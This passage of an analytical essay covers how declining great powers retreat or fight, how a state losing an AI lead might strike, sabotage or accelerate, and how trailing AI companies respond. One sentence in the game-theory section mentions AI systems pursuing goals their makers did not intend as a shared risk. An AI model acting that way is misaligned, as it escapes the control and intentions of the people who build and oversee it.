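Some scholars think a large American withdrawal would be dangerous even if no rival immediately took America's place. In their 2012/13 article *Don't Come Home, America*, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defend what they call deep engagement, under which the United States protects partners in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. They call a disengaged United States "the devil we don't know" and retrenchment "a massive experiment".

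Their argument depends on how allies and their neighbours would react. Without American protection, Japan and South Korea would probably arm themselves, and China might respond dangerously. Some former allies might build nuclear weapons, which could lead their neighbours to do the same. The United States would also lose its ability to restrain its partners. *Why America Should Not Retrench*, a 2013 Belfer Center policy brief by the same authors, adds that American protection encourages allies to support the dollar and trade rules that suit the United States.

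The Korean case partly supports both sides. In the early 1970s South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme, largely because it feared that the Americans would leave. By 1976 it had stopped under American pressure. A partial withdrawal thus encouraged an ally to seek the bomb, as Brooks and his colleagues would expect, but the United States had enough influence to prevent it because it could threaten to withdraw its remaining troops and aid. It would have had much less influence if it had left completely.

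This suggests that the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Graefrath mainly defends partial withdrawals and those that leave a loyal government in charge, while Brooks and colleagues criticize proposals to end or drastically reduce American commitments in whole regions. They do disagree about withdrawals between these extremes, but neither side has many cases of them.

Brooks and his co-authors also question whether retrenchment would make the United States stronger. They expected military spending to fall to just under 3 per cent of GDP by 2017, and say there is no systematic evidence that spending at that level would harm growth or that even drastic cuts would improve it. A rough calculation supports them. If the United States had cut defence spending from 4.5 per cent of GDP, its level when they wrote, to 3 per cent and invested the difference at an annual return of 10 per cent,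 its economy would have grown about 0.15 percentage points faster each year. China was then growing more than five points faster than the United States. Savings matter more to a state with a much heavier military burden, as the Soviet Union had in the 1980s.

Advocates of retrenchment reply that the United States would be safe without most of these commitments. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* argues that no state is likely to dominate Europe and Asia whatever the United States does. It also argues that American alliances will probably fail to prevent war where war is most likely, and are mostly unnecessary elsewhere. Even if this is correct, it answers only part of the case for keeping the commitments, because a nuclear arms race among former allies could be dangerous without producing a dominant power.

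### How rising powers treat declining ones

A declining power's safety also depends on how the rising power chooses to use its new strength. In *Partnership or Predation*, Shifrinson identifies two factors behind this choice. A rising power tends to support a declining one that can help it against another great power, and to prey on one that cannot. It acts more cautiously if the declining power still has strong conventional forces.

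| | Declining power has strong forces | Declining power has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against another great power | Bolstering: limited help | Strengthening: sustained and costly help |
| Not useful | Weakening: gradual pressure | Relegation: an all-out effort, short of war, to end its great-power status |

Under the theory, a state that retrenches by cutting its army moves from the left column to the right. This may bring it more help if the rising power needs a partner, but otherwise it invites harsher treatment. Whether military cuts are safe therefore depends partly on whether the rising power has other rivals.

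Britain was in the favourable position after 1945. At first the United States gave it limited help, including a $3.75 billion loan in 1946 that required Britain to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars. When Britain did so in July 1947, it lost dollars so quickly that it had to stop within weeks. Its economy had nearly collapsed the previous winter, and American leaders had come to fear that the Soviet Union would fill the space Britain was leaving. The United States then gave Britain $3.2 billion of the Marshall Plan's $13 billion and let the British government help shape the terms. Britain was no more democratic in 1947 than in 1945, so shared ideology cannot easily explain why the help increased.

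Shifrinson also argues that the Soviet Union supported Britain until 1947, hoping to use it against the United States. Soviet diplomats did expect the two capitalist powers to quarrel. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, a roundtable on Shifrinson's book, finds this argument unconvincing. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share of Italy's former colonies and a base on the Turkish Straits, both of which threatened Britain's position in the Mediterranean. Maxim Litvinov, a senior Soviet diplomat, wrote that the Soviet Union would need American support to "knock Britain down from her positions". Stalin did hold back from helping the Greek communists, but Larson thinks this was to secure British restraint in Poland. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the book is more favourable and accepts that Soviet policy moved from courting Britain to weakening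 it.

Her objection matters beyond this case, because the same act can look like support or self-interest. Another contributor, Stacie Goddard, points out that a declining state's usefulness also depends on its politics. She notes that in Shifrinson's own account, Britain became less useful to the Soviet Union because a change of government brought anti-Soviet politicians to power. This makes the theory harder to apply in advance.

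### The Soviet retreat

The Soviet Union had no such value to the United States in the late 1980s, because the United States had no other great-power rival. American policy under Reagan was fairly cautious. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep the Russians well behind, but "not so far behind that they become desperate and dangerous", as The Federalist quotes him.

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw some tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The next year he let the region's communist governments fall. In Shifrinson's account, the Bush administration adopted a strategy of relegation once the Soviet position had crumbled. Between January and October 1990 it worked to bring a united Germany into NATO, speed up the Soviet withdrawal and prevent any new European security system from replacing NATO. Bush also refused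 Gorbachev's request for a $15–20 billion loan. By the summer of 1991 American officials had become more afraid of a disorderly collapse and of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons, so they eased the pressure.

Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, remember the policy differently. They say Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted Gorbachev to succeed and invited the Soviet Union to send a liaison mission to NATO. They have an interest in defending a policy they helped make, but Larson fairly objects that many of Shifrinson's documents come from lower-level officials, whose memos do not necessarily show what the president wanted.

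The United States gained a great deal, whatever its motives. The Soviet Union still had more than 400,000 troops in East Germany in early 1990, which gave it leverage. West Germany agreed to provide about 15 billion marks in grants and interest-free credit towards their departure. According to Shifrinson, American officials also gave informal assurances that NATO would not expand eastward, then retreated from them during the same negotiations. Historians dispute what the officials promised. But once its troops had left, Moscow could do little to enforce any assurance, and three of its former allies joined NATO in 1999. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes, though the Soviet Union accepted the risk instead of fighting.

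Nobody invaded the Soviet Union after it retreated, but the retreat was a disaster by most other standards, because the state broke apart in December 1991. Retrenchment was only one cause. The economy was failing, the republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev's political reforms had made it harder to hold the country together by force. Another Soviet leader might have kept the troops in place and only delayed the crisis, or might have started a war.

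Predation also had drawbacks for the United States. Writing in the roundtable before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Jeffrey Taliaferro argued that pushing the Soviet Union out of the ranks of the great powers could not guarantee that Russia would remain weak. Russian leaders resented their exclusion from NATO and their loss of status, and Russia regained some of its strength.

### British concessions to Germany

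Britain accommodated Germany in the 1930s without retrenching. In 1935 it agreed to let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. It accepted the remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and the annexation of Austria in March 1938, and at Munich that September it agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Meanwhile, British defence spending roughly doubled between 1936 and 1938.

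In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy distinguish three reasons for appeasing a rival. A government may hope to remove the rival's grievances for good, to calm a lesser threat so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to arm and find allies. They argue that Britain mainly wanted time. By the Rhineland crisis, British leaders believed the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour, but they expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. On this reading, they understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war permanently.

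Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) debated the argument that Britain appeased Germany to delay war in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*, which appeared in the journal that had published the argument. Some of the best-known evidence is hard to fit with it. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", which he would not have needed to believe if he wanted only to delay a war.

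The pace of rearmament is also mixed evidence that Britain made concessions to buy time. Britain spent heavily on fighters and radar, but the Cabinet did not agree to equip a large army for the Continent until February 1939, and conscription began only that spring. *When states appease* (2014) argues that Chamberlain wanted to reduce the danger from Germany while facing strong party and electoral pressure to spend money at home, and that concessions let him pursue both aims. This explains the slow growth of the army better than a simple wish to buy time does. But the motives can coexist, and ministers did not all share the same ones. The evidence that Britain used the time to arm is stronger than the evidence that it made concessions mainly for that purpose.

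The year's delay between Munich and the war probably improved Britain's air defences more than it improved the allies' chances on land. In September 1938 only a few British fighter squadrons had modern Hurricanes, and the first Spitfire squadron was still receiving its aircraft. A year later most squadrons had Hurricanes or Spitfires, and a chain of radar stations covered the east and south coasts. But Germany gained too. Czechoslovakia had more than thirty divisions and strong border defences before Munich, and Germany took over the Czech arms industry after occupying the rest of the country in March 1939. Three of the ten German armoured divisions that attacked in the west in 1940 relied heavily on Czech tanks.

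If Ripsman and Levy are right about what British leaders expected, Germany was the state with limited time to act. In November 1937 Hitler told his military leaders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its rivals were rearming and its relative strength would decline after that. British rearmament, which the concessions were supposed to protect, gave him a reason to fight sooner.

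## Whether a state losing its AI lead would pull back or strike

No state has yet lost an AI lead to a rival, so research on what would happen next relies on theory, game models and exercises. Most of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some strategists expect that the first state to build such systems would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely.

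Either side in an AI race could see itself as the declining power. The leader may see its lead shrink, while a state that is already behind may fear that the leader is about to gain a permanent advantage. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both situations and classifies the preventive steps a government might take. Germany in 1914 and the United States around 1950 were still strong when their generals argued for war, but in an AI race the government with the most to fear from waiting may be the weaker one.

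### Four variables behind a preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examined three scenarios in which states might go to war over AGI. It concluded that war was unlikely overall, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows its value and may have better means of attack, while a state without it has to rely on a forecast. If the report is right, the greater danger of war comes from a state that is about to lose its lead.

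In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes four variables from the paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The risk of attack depends first on the shift in power that leaders expect. It is highest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to reach AGI will stay ahead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind still has time to catch up. Specialists in 2026 disagreed about nearly all of these points.

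Leaders also have to judge whether an attack would work. If AGI requires a few giant data centres, an attacker has obvious targets, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicate sites. Iran showed that such buildings are vulnerable when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Stopping the whole AI programme of a country the size of China or the United States would be much harder than hitting a few buildings.

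The third variable is how much harm a state risks by attacking. That risk is very high for the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons. The last variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable because the rival will attack or make intolerable demands once it is stronger. The United States and China have a dangerous dispute over Taiwan, but in 2026 they were still trading and negotiating.

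Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that either country would start a preventive war under present conditions. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace.

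### How strongly leaders would have to believe

The researcher Oscar Delaney makes the most direct argument that the risk of war is significant in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. No other state could then punish it for breaking a promise, which would make the commitment problem so severe that it might be in rivals' interest to fight early. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Levy's terms it would usually be preventive.

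One reader who had studied the question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because the leading state would have to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces reliably. Another expected superintelligence to be mostly a commercial product, with military uses that spread as gradually as those of computers did. Both replies dispute the size of the shift that causes the commitment problem, not the logic of the problem itself, and a rough calculation shows how much the size of the shift matters.

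Suppose everything a state has is worth 100, and it would lose 80 if a rival dominated it. A strike on the rival's AI programme has an even chance of stopping it for good. The state loses 5 if the rival retaliates conventionally and all 100 if the strike leads to nuclear war. The state gains by striking if it expects the strike to prevent more loss than it causes.

| Leaders' beliefs | Expected loss averted | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
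|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a decisive advantage, 50% chance the rival would use it to dominate | 2 | None |
| 50% chance of the advantage, 50% chance of its use | 10 | 5% |
| 90% chance of the advantage, 90% chance of its use | 32 | 29% |
| The same beliefs, but the strike works only 20% of the time | 13 | 8% |

The first two rows use the reader's figure and Delaney's, and the other numbers are invented. On Delaney's odds, a strike makes sense only if leaders are confident that it will stay limited. If they were nearly certain about the rival's power and intentions, a strike would make sense even at a large nuclear risk. Dispersing the data centres removes most of the incentive to strike even if the attacker's fears stay the same, which supports Burdette and Demelash's advice.

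A failed strike might convince the victim that it needs superintelligence to survive, but the only harm the calculation counts from a failed strike is its cost.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of attack could keep the peace. Under its proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" or MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting perhaps with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back from such a bid. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence.

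The proposal would give a declining power an option between going to war and accepting its decline. It resembles a standing threat to bomb a rival's nuclear programme, except that the targets would belong to a nuclear power.

RAND researchers object that the threat of a strike is not believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of them, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war.

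Even fairly reliable spies could produce mostly false alarms about a rival's intelligence explosion. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any given month that a rival has begun one, and that spies detect a real explosion 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. When they report an explosion, the chance that it is real is only about 16 per cent, so a government that struck at every warning would usually be attacking when no explosion had begun. Observers can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but, as Delaney notes, they have much more trouble telling what is running inside it.

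MAIM and the RAND proposals also conflict over data centres. The threat of sabotage deters only if each side's facilities remain vulnerable, whereas Burdette and Demelash want them to be hard to destroy. During the Cold War the superpowers faced a similar choice over missile defence and for a time agreed to limit it. The cases differ because a state that accepted vulnerable data centres would expose a large part of its economy, and it could not be sure that a rival would attack only in response to a bid for dominance.

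Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by sabotaging, so both end up with 1. In Root's model, mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

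The rivalry got worse when Root added "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the game. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish cheating. Cooperation became possible when Root added risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Sabotage actually happens in the equilibrium of Root's simplest game, unlike in the peace that MAIM is meant to produce.

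### Speeding up instead

A state that is losing its lead can also speed up its own AI development. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, one country will develop AGI first and gain more than the other, and neither can attack.

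In an example with invented numbers, the winner gets 10 and the other country gets 4. Each has an even chance of winning if they choose the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance. If the winner accelerated, the AGI it builds is riskier, which lowers both countries' payoffs.

| Country's choice | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, risk costs 1.5 | 7.00 | 4.75 |
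| Accelerate, risk costs 1.5 | 7.15 | 5.50 |
| Normal pace, risk costs 3 | 7.00 | 3.70 |
| Accelerate, risk costs 3 | 6.10 | 4.00 |

If the risk reduces payoffs by only 1.5, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at a normal pace. If it reduces them by 3, a country accelerates only if it expects its rival to, so an agreement to go slowly can hold. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that cooperation becomes more stable as the perceived risks grow relative to the prize, but fear of the other side can still produce a race.

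A state whose AI lead is shrinking may be most likely to respond by accelerating its own AI development, which a study limited to withdrawal and war would miss. Acceleration is a form of internal balancing, comparable to building more dreadnoughts. It is peaceful, but it is the opposite of retrenchment because it increases the state's spending.

### Reassurance from the state that is ahead

The leading state could reduce its rivals' incentive to attack by convincing them that it will not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) explores how the United States might do this. The paper uses "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made doing so easy. Such restraint is a concession by the rising power, so it differs from accommodation by a declining state.

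A US promise not to use AI to dominate other states faces two problems. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may be too small once AI has made it much more powerful. Suppose breaking the promise would do 5 units of harm to its reputation. The promise is believable while breaking it would bring only 3 units of benefit, but not once it would bring 50. The "type shift" problem is that intentions can change. A new president may want something different, and the same president may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

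Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate others later. These include diplomacy, rules about who may use military AI, and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the instructions that govern an AI system's behaviour. The more powerful options depend on technology that does not exist yet. Delaney similarly hopes for AI that refuses to help its own government overpower other nations, or for lie detectors good enough to verify what leaders intend.

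They concede that these measures would probably fail if a rival was certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But a real rival would be unsure about both points and might expect to catch up later. Even partial reassurance can make a strike unattractive. In the third row of the calculation above, lowering the perceived chance of domination from 90 to 50 per cent cuts the nuclear risk worth taking from 29 to about 14 per cent.

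A pullback may have to include companies. American firms are building the leading systems, but a rival may not see much difference between them and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint over threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in a RAND paper published in April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making it less frightening to fall behind. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They compare this with the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and they aim neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Of these proposals, theirs comes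 closest to a peaceful plan for a state that may lose its lead, but it would be expensive, so it is not retrenchment by MacDonald and Parent's definition.

### The historical conditions applied to AI

MacDonald and Parent's four conditions for retrenchment would give less clear results for a United States that had lost the AI lead to China than they do for the Middle East.

Allies could take over only part of the American role. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan supply memory and materials. These allies can help the United States limit China's access to hardware, but none has AI companies that could replace American ones as leaders, so there is no successor state in Haynes's terms. A middle power such as Britain is better placed to pull back, because it can rely on American AI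 systems much as it has relied on American protection.

A state would also find it hard to give way on AI in one area without losing ground in others. Britain could give way over Venezuela without weakening its position in India, but the same AI system may help run factories, write software, plan military operations and break into networks. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that general-purpose technologies have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A government could safely let a rival lead in consumer chatbots, but it would struggle to confine a loss of general capability to one field. Chip production also ties the AI race to Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues fear that competition could help turn a crisis there into a war.

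The strongest reason to expect peace is that a state may gain little by attacking. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons. A state planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once could never test the plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a state with inferior AI would remain safe from invasion. Fearon's own model explains why sudden shifts in power cause war, but he doubts that AI will produce a large enough shift.

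Others are less confident. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, while navies would still be commissioning submarines designed for an ocean where they were much harder to detect.

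Rank counts against retrenchment because the United States and China have the two largest economies, so only one of the four conditions clearly favours a peaceful retreat. Around half of the historical powers with two or fewer favourable conditions still retrenched. But those powers had fallen in GDP rank, and there is no evidence that the rate would be similar for states that lose technological leadership.

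### A slow loss or a sudden one

The speed of the shift probably matters more than any of these conditions. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), which summarises the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI brings gradual benefits, the lagging country loses more by fighting than by falling somewhat further behind. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, they argue, that country must choose between striking while it still can and accepting permanent inferiority.

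Losing an AI lead gradually would resemble most great-power declines since 1870, while a sudden loss would be closer to what German generals feared in 1914. But those generals still expected to have a few years, whereas some AI strategists imagine a state losing power within months, with no later effort able to reverse it. We can't infer much from counts of past declines about how a great power would respond to such a loss.

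For leaders to expect such a loss, they would have to believe several things at once:

- **A small lead would grow.** *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion.
- **Better AI would quickly become military power.** Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb the technology. New weapons also require factories, testing and training.
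- **The advantage would defeat nuclear deterrence.** Otherwise the weaker state could still threaten unbearable retaliation.
- **The rival would stay ahead.** Stolen designs or independent discoveries could erase a lead, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.
- **The rival would use its power ruthlessly.** A state does not need to fight over an advantage it expects an ally to gain.

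If leaders gave each of these five beliefs a 70 per cent chance of being true and treated them as independent, they would put the chance that all five were true at only 17 per cent. But the beliefs tend to go together. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion is also more likely to think that it would solve weapons production and missile defence, so a few influential advisers might be close to certain about all five.

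Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage. Modern armies adapt to their opponents, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win, and AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make wars between great powers hard to win decisively. Policymakers who accept this have less reason to race or to attack.

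Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. A disarming first strike may be impossible, but fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could still lead to an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) provides some evidence for this from a RAND exercise in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The players were not risking a real war, so the exercise is better evidence of how beliefs affect recommendations than of what a president would order.

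This makes it hard to decide how much to tell governments. Clark asks whether it is safer to explain the power of advanced AI to leaders or to leave them sceptical, since believing in that power is one thing that could lead them to attack. In the volume, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is the greater danger and that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Delaney thinks openness would probably lower the risk of war but admits that an accurate report could alarm a rival. Openness seems more likely to help when the true lead is small than when one state is about to pull away.

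### What the United States and China have done

American policy since 2022 has mainly been containment. That October, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls had the same purpose as a preventive attack, to preserve a lead by slowing the rival, but were much milder.

The United States then loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In December it said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but it kept the newest chips off limits. Some supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If that was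 the aim, selling older chips was partly another form of containment. Combining limited sales with restrictions also resembles hedging, though there is little sign that the administration meant it as a test of Chinese intentions in Yoder's sense.

China responded by building up its own chip industry and using its control of other materials. In October 2025 it announced wide restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need. The next month China and the United States suspended some of their measures for a year, including those restrictions and an American rule that had extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This exchange is the clearest example of accommodation because both sides agreed to give something up. However, it was temporary, and it settled a trade dispute rather than who would lead in AI.

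On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither country had agreed to limit its AI development, and on 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The talks could reduce the risk of misunderstanding and might later produce concessions, but without agreed limits they fit hedging better than accommodation.

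| Conduct | Best classification | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls from 2022 | Containment | Preserving an existing lead |
| Sales of selected chips from 2025 | Hedging, with some containment | Revenue and influence while keeping the best chips |
| Mutual suspension of trade measures, November 2025 | Accommodation | A temporary trade settlement |
| AI talks announced in September 2026 | Hedging | Communication, with no agreed limits on AI |

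American behaviour suggests that leaders do not fully believe AI will bring a sudden and decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a government that took this literally would be unlikely to sell powerful chips to its main rival. China has not behaved as if it faced imminent domination either, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's restraint is therefore weak evidence that a state that expected to lose everything would also hold back.

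None of these episodes tests how a state behaves after losing its AI lead. American companies still had the strongest models in the autumn of 2026, and China had never held the overall lead. Such a loss would also be hard to date. SLDinfo points out that governments have no established measure of national AI computing power comparable to a count of nuclear weapons, and different tests can put different systems first. Under a rule like MacDonald and Parent's, the loss would have to last five years to count as decline, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the talks of September 2026.

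## What AI companies do when they fall behind

AI companies overtake one another far more often than great powers do. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of AI models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's lasted just over three months.

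If each model held first place for seven weeks, about 37 would do so during the five years that MacDonald and Parent require for a great power's decline. But Epoch measures time in first place by model, so a company can lead for longer by replacing its own best model with a better one.

A loss of first place could reasonably count as lasting if the former leader goes a full year and releases at least two major models without regaining it. A year is about seven times the median tenure in first place, and requiring two releases avoids counting a company that is only between models. These cutoffs are arbitrary, as is the five-year cutoff used for states.

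A company that stays four months behind the leader is keeping pace, but it is losing ground if the gap grows to eight months, even if it never led. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

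### Cutting, buying and spending

Meta fell behind in 2025 and responded by spending more. Its Llama 3.1 model had come close to the best closed models in the summer of 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In June, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta reported capital spending of about $72 billion for 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for the year.

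Apple postponed a more capable version of its assistant Siri in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next generation of models. Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Relying on a rival in this way is burden-shifting, and it cost very little compared with Meta's spending. Apple could depend on Google partly because it makes most of its money from devices.

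OpenAI narrowed its efforts when Google caught up with it. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, the Wall Street Journal reported. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. The memo changed OpenAI's priorities, but it is not evidence that the company's total costs fell.

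Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT caught it off guard. The start-up Inflection AI largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Reuters reported that Microsoft would pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses.

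Others tried to restrain the company ahead of them. In December 2024, Meta asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their partnership harmed competition. In March 2023, the month he registered the company that became xAI, Musk had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up, but many people with no AI company signed the same letter, so his signature alone is weak evidence of his motive.

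There is less evidence that companies loosen their safety commitments because they have fallen behind. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Both companies were at or near the front of the field when they made these changes, and were preparing for a rival that might be less careful.

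Of these cases, Apple fits retrenchment best and Meta fits it worst. Both were rich, but Meta's leaders thought they needed a leading model of their own, while Apple's were willing to buy one. Inflection had no other business to pay for years of catching up. These are all well-known cases, and a small company that quietly stopped training large models would attract much less attention than Meta did, so we can't use them to calculate how often trailing companies cut back.

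### Whether cuts help a company recover

Business researchers have argued over the same problem of cause and effect that makes the recovery of declining powers hard to interpret. In *Turnaround* (1992), Keith Robbins and John Pearce studied 32 American textile manufacturers whose performance had declined. They concluded that retrenchment, meaning reducing costs and assets, was essential to recovery, and that companies in severe trouble needed to sell assets as well as cut costs.

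Vincent Barker and Mark Mone replied in a 1994 article that the companies had retrenched because their performance had fallen steeply, and that the evidence did not show that the cuts caused the later improvement. Pearce and Robbins defended their conclusion in the same journal.

Cuts could appear to help a company even if they did nothing. Suppose that bad luck causes part of every company's decline, and that each company regains half of what it lost once its luck returns to normal. Companies whose profit margins fell by 12 percentage points will then regain 6, and those that lost 4 points will regain 2. If only the first group made cuts, and the cuts had no effect, the companies that retrenched would still improve three times as much as the others. To avoid crediting the cuts with this difference, researchers would have to compare companies that had declined equally far.

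Even if Robbins and Pearce were right about textile companies, their result might not apply to AI companies. A textile company can close an unprofitable mill and keep making the same cloth in another. An AI company that trains fewer or smaller models to save money may become more profitable, but it will probably fall further behind in capability. Whether retrenchment works for an AI company therefore depends on whether recovery means making money or regaining the lead.

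### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

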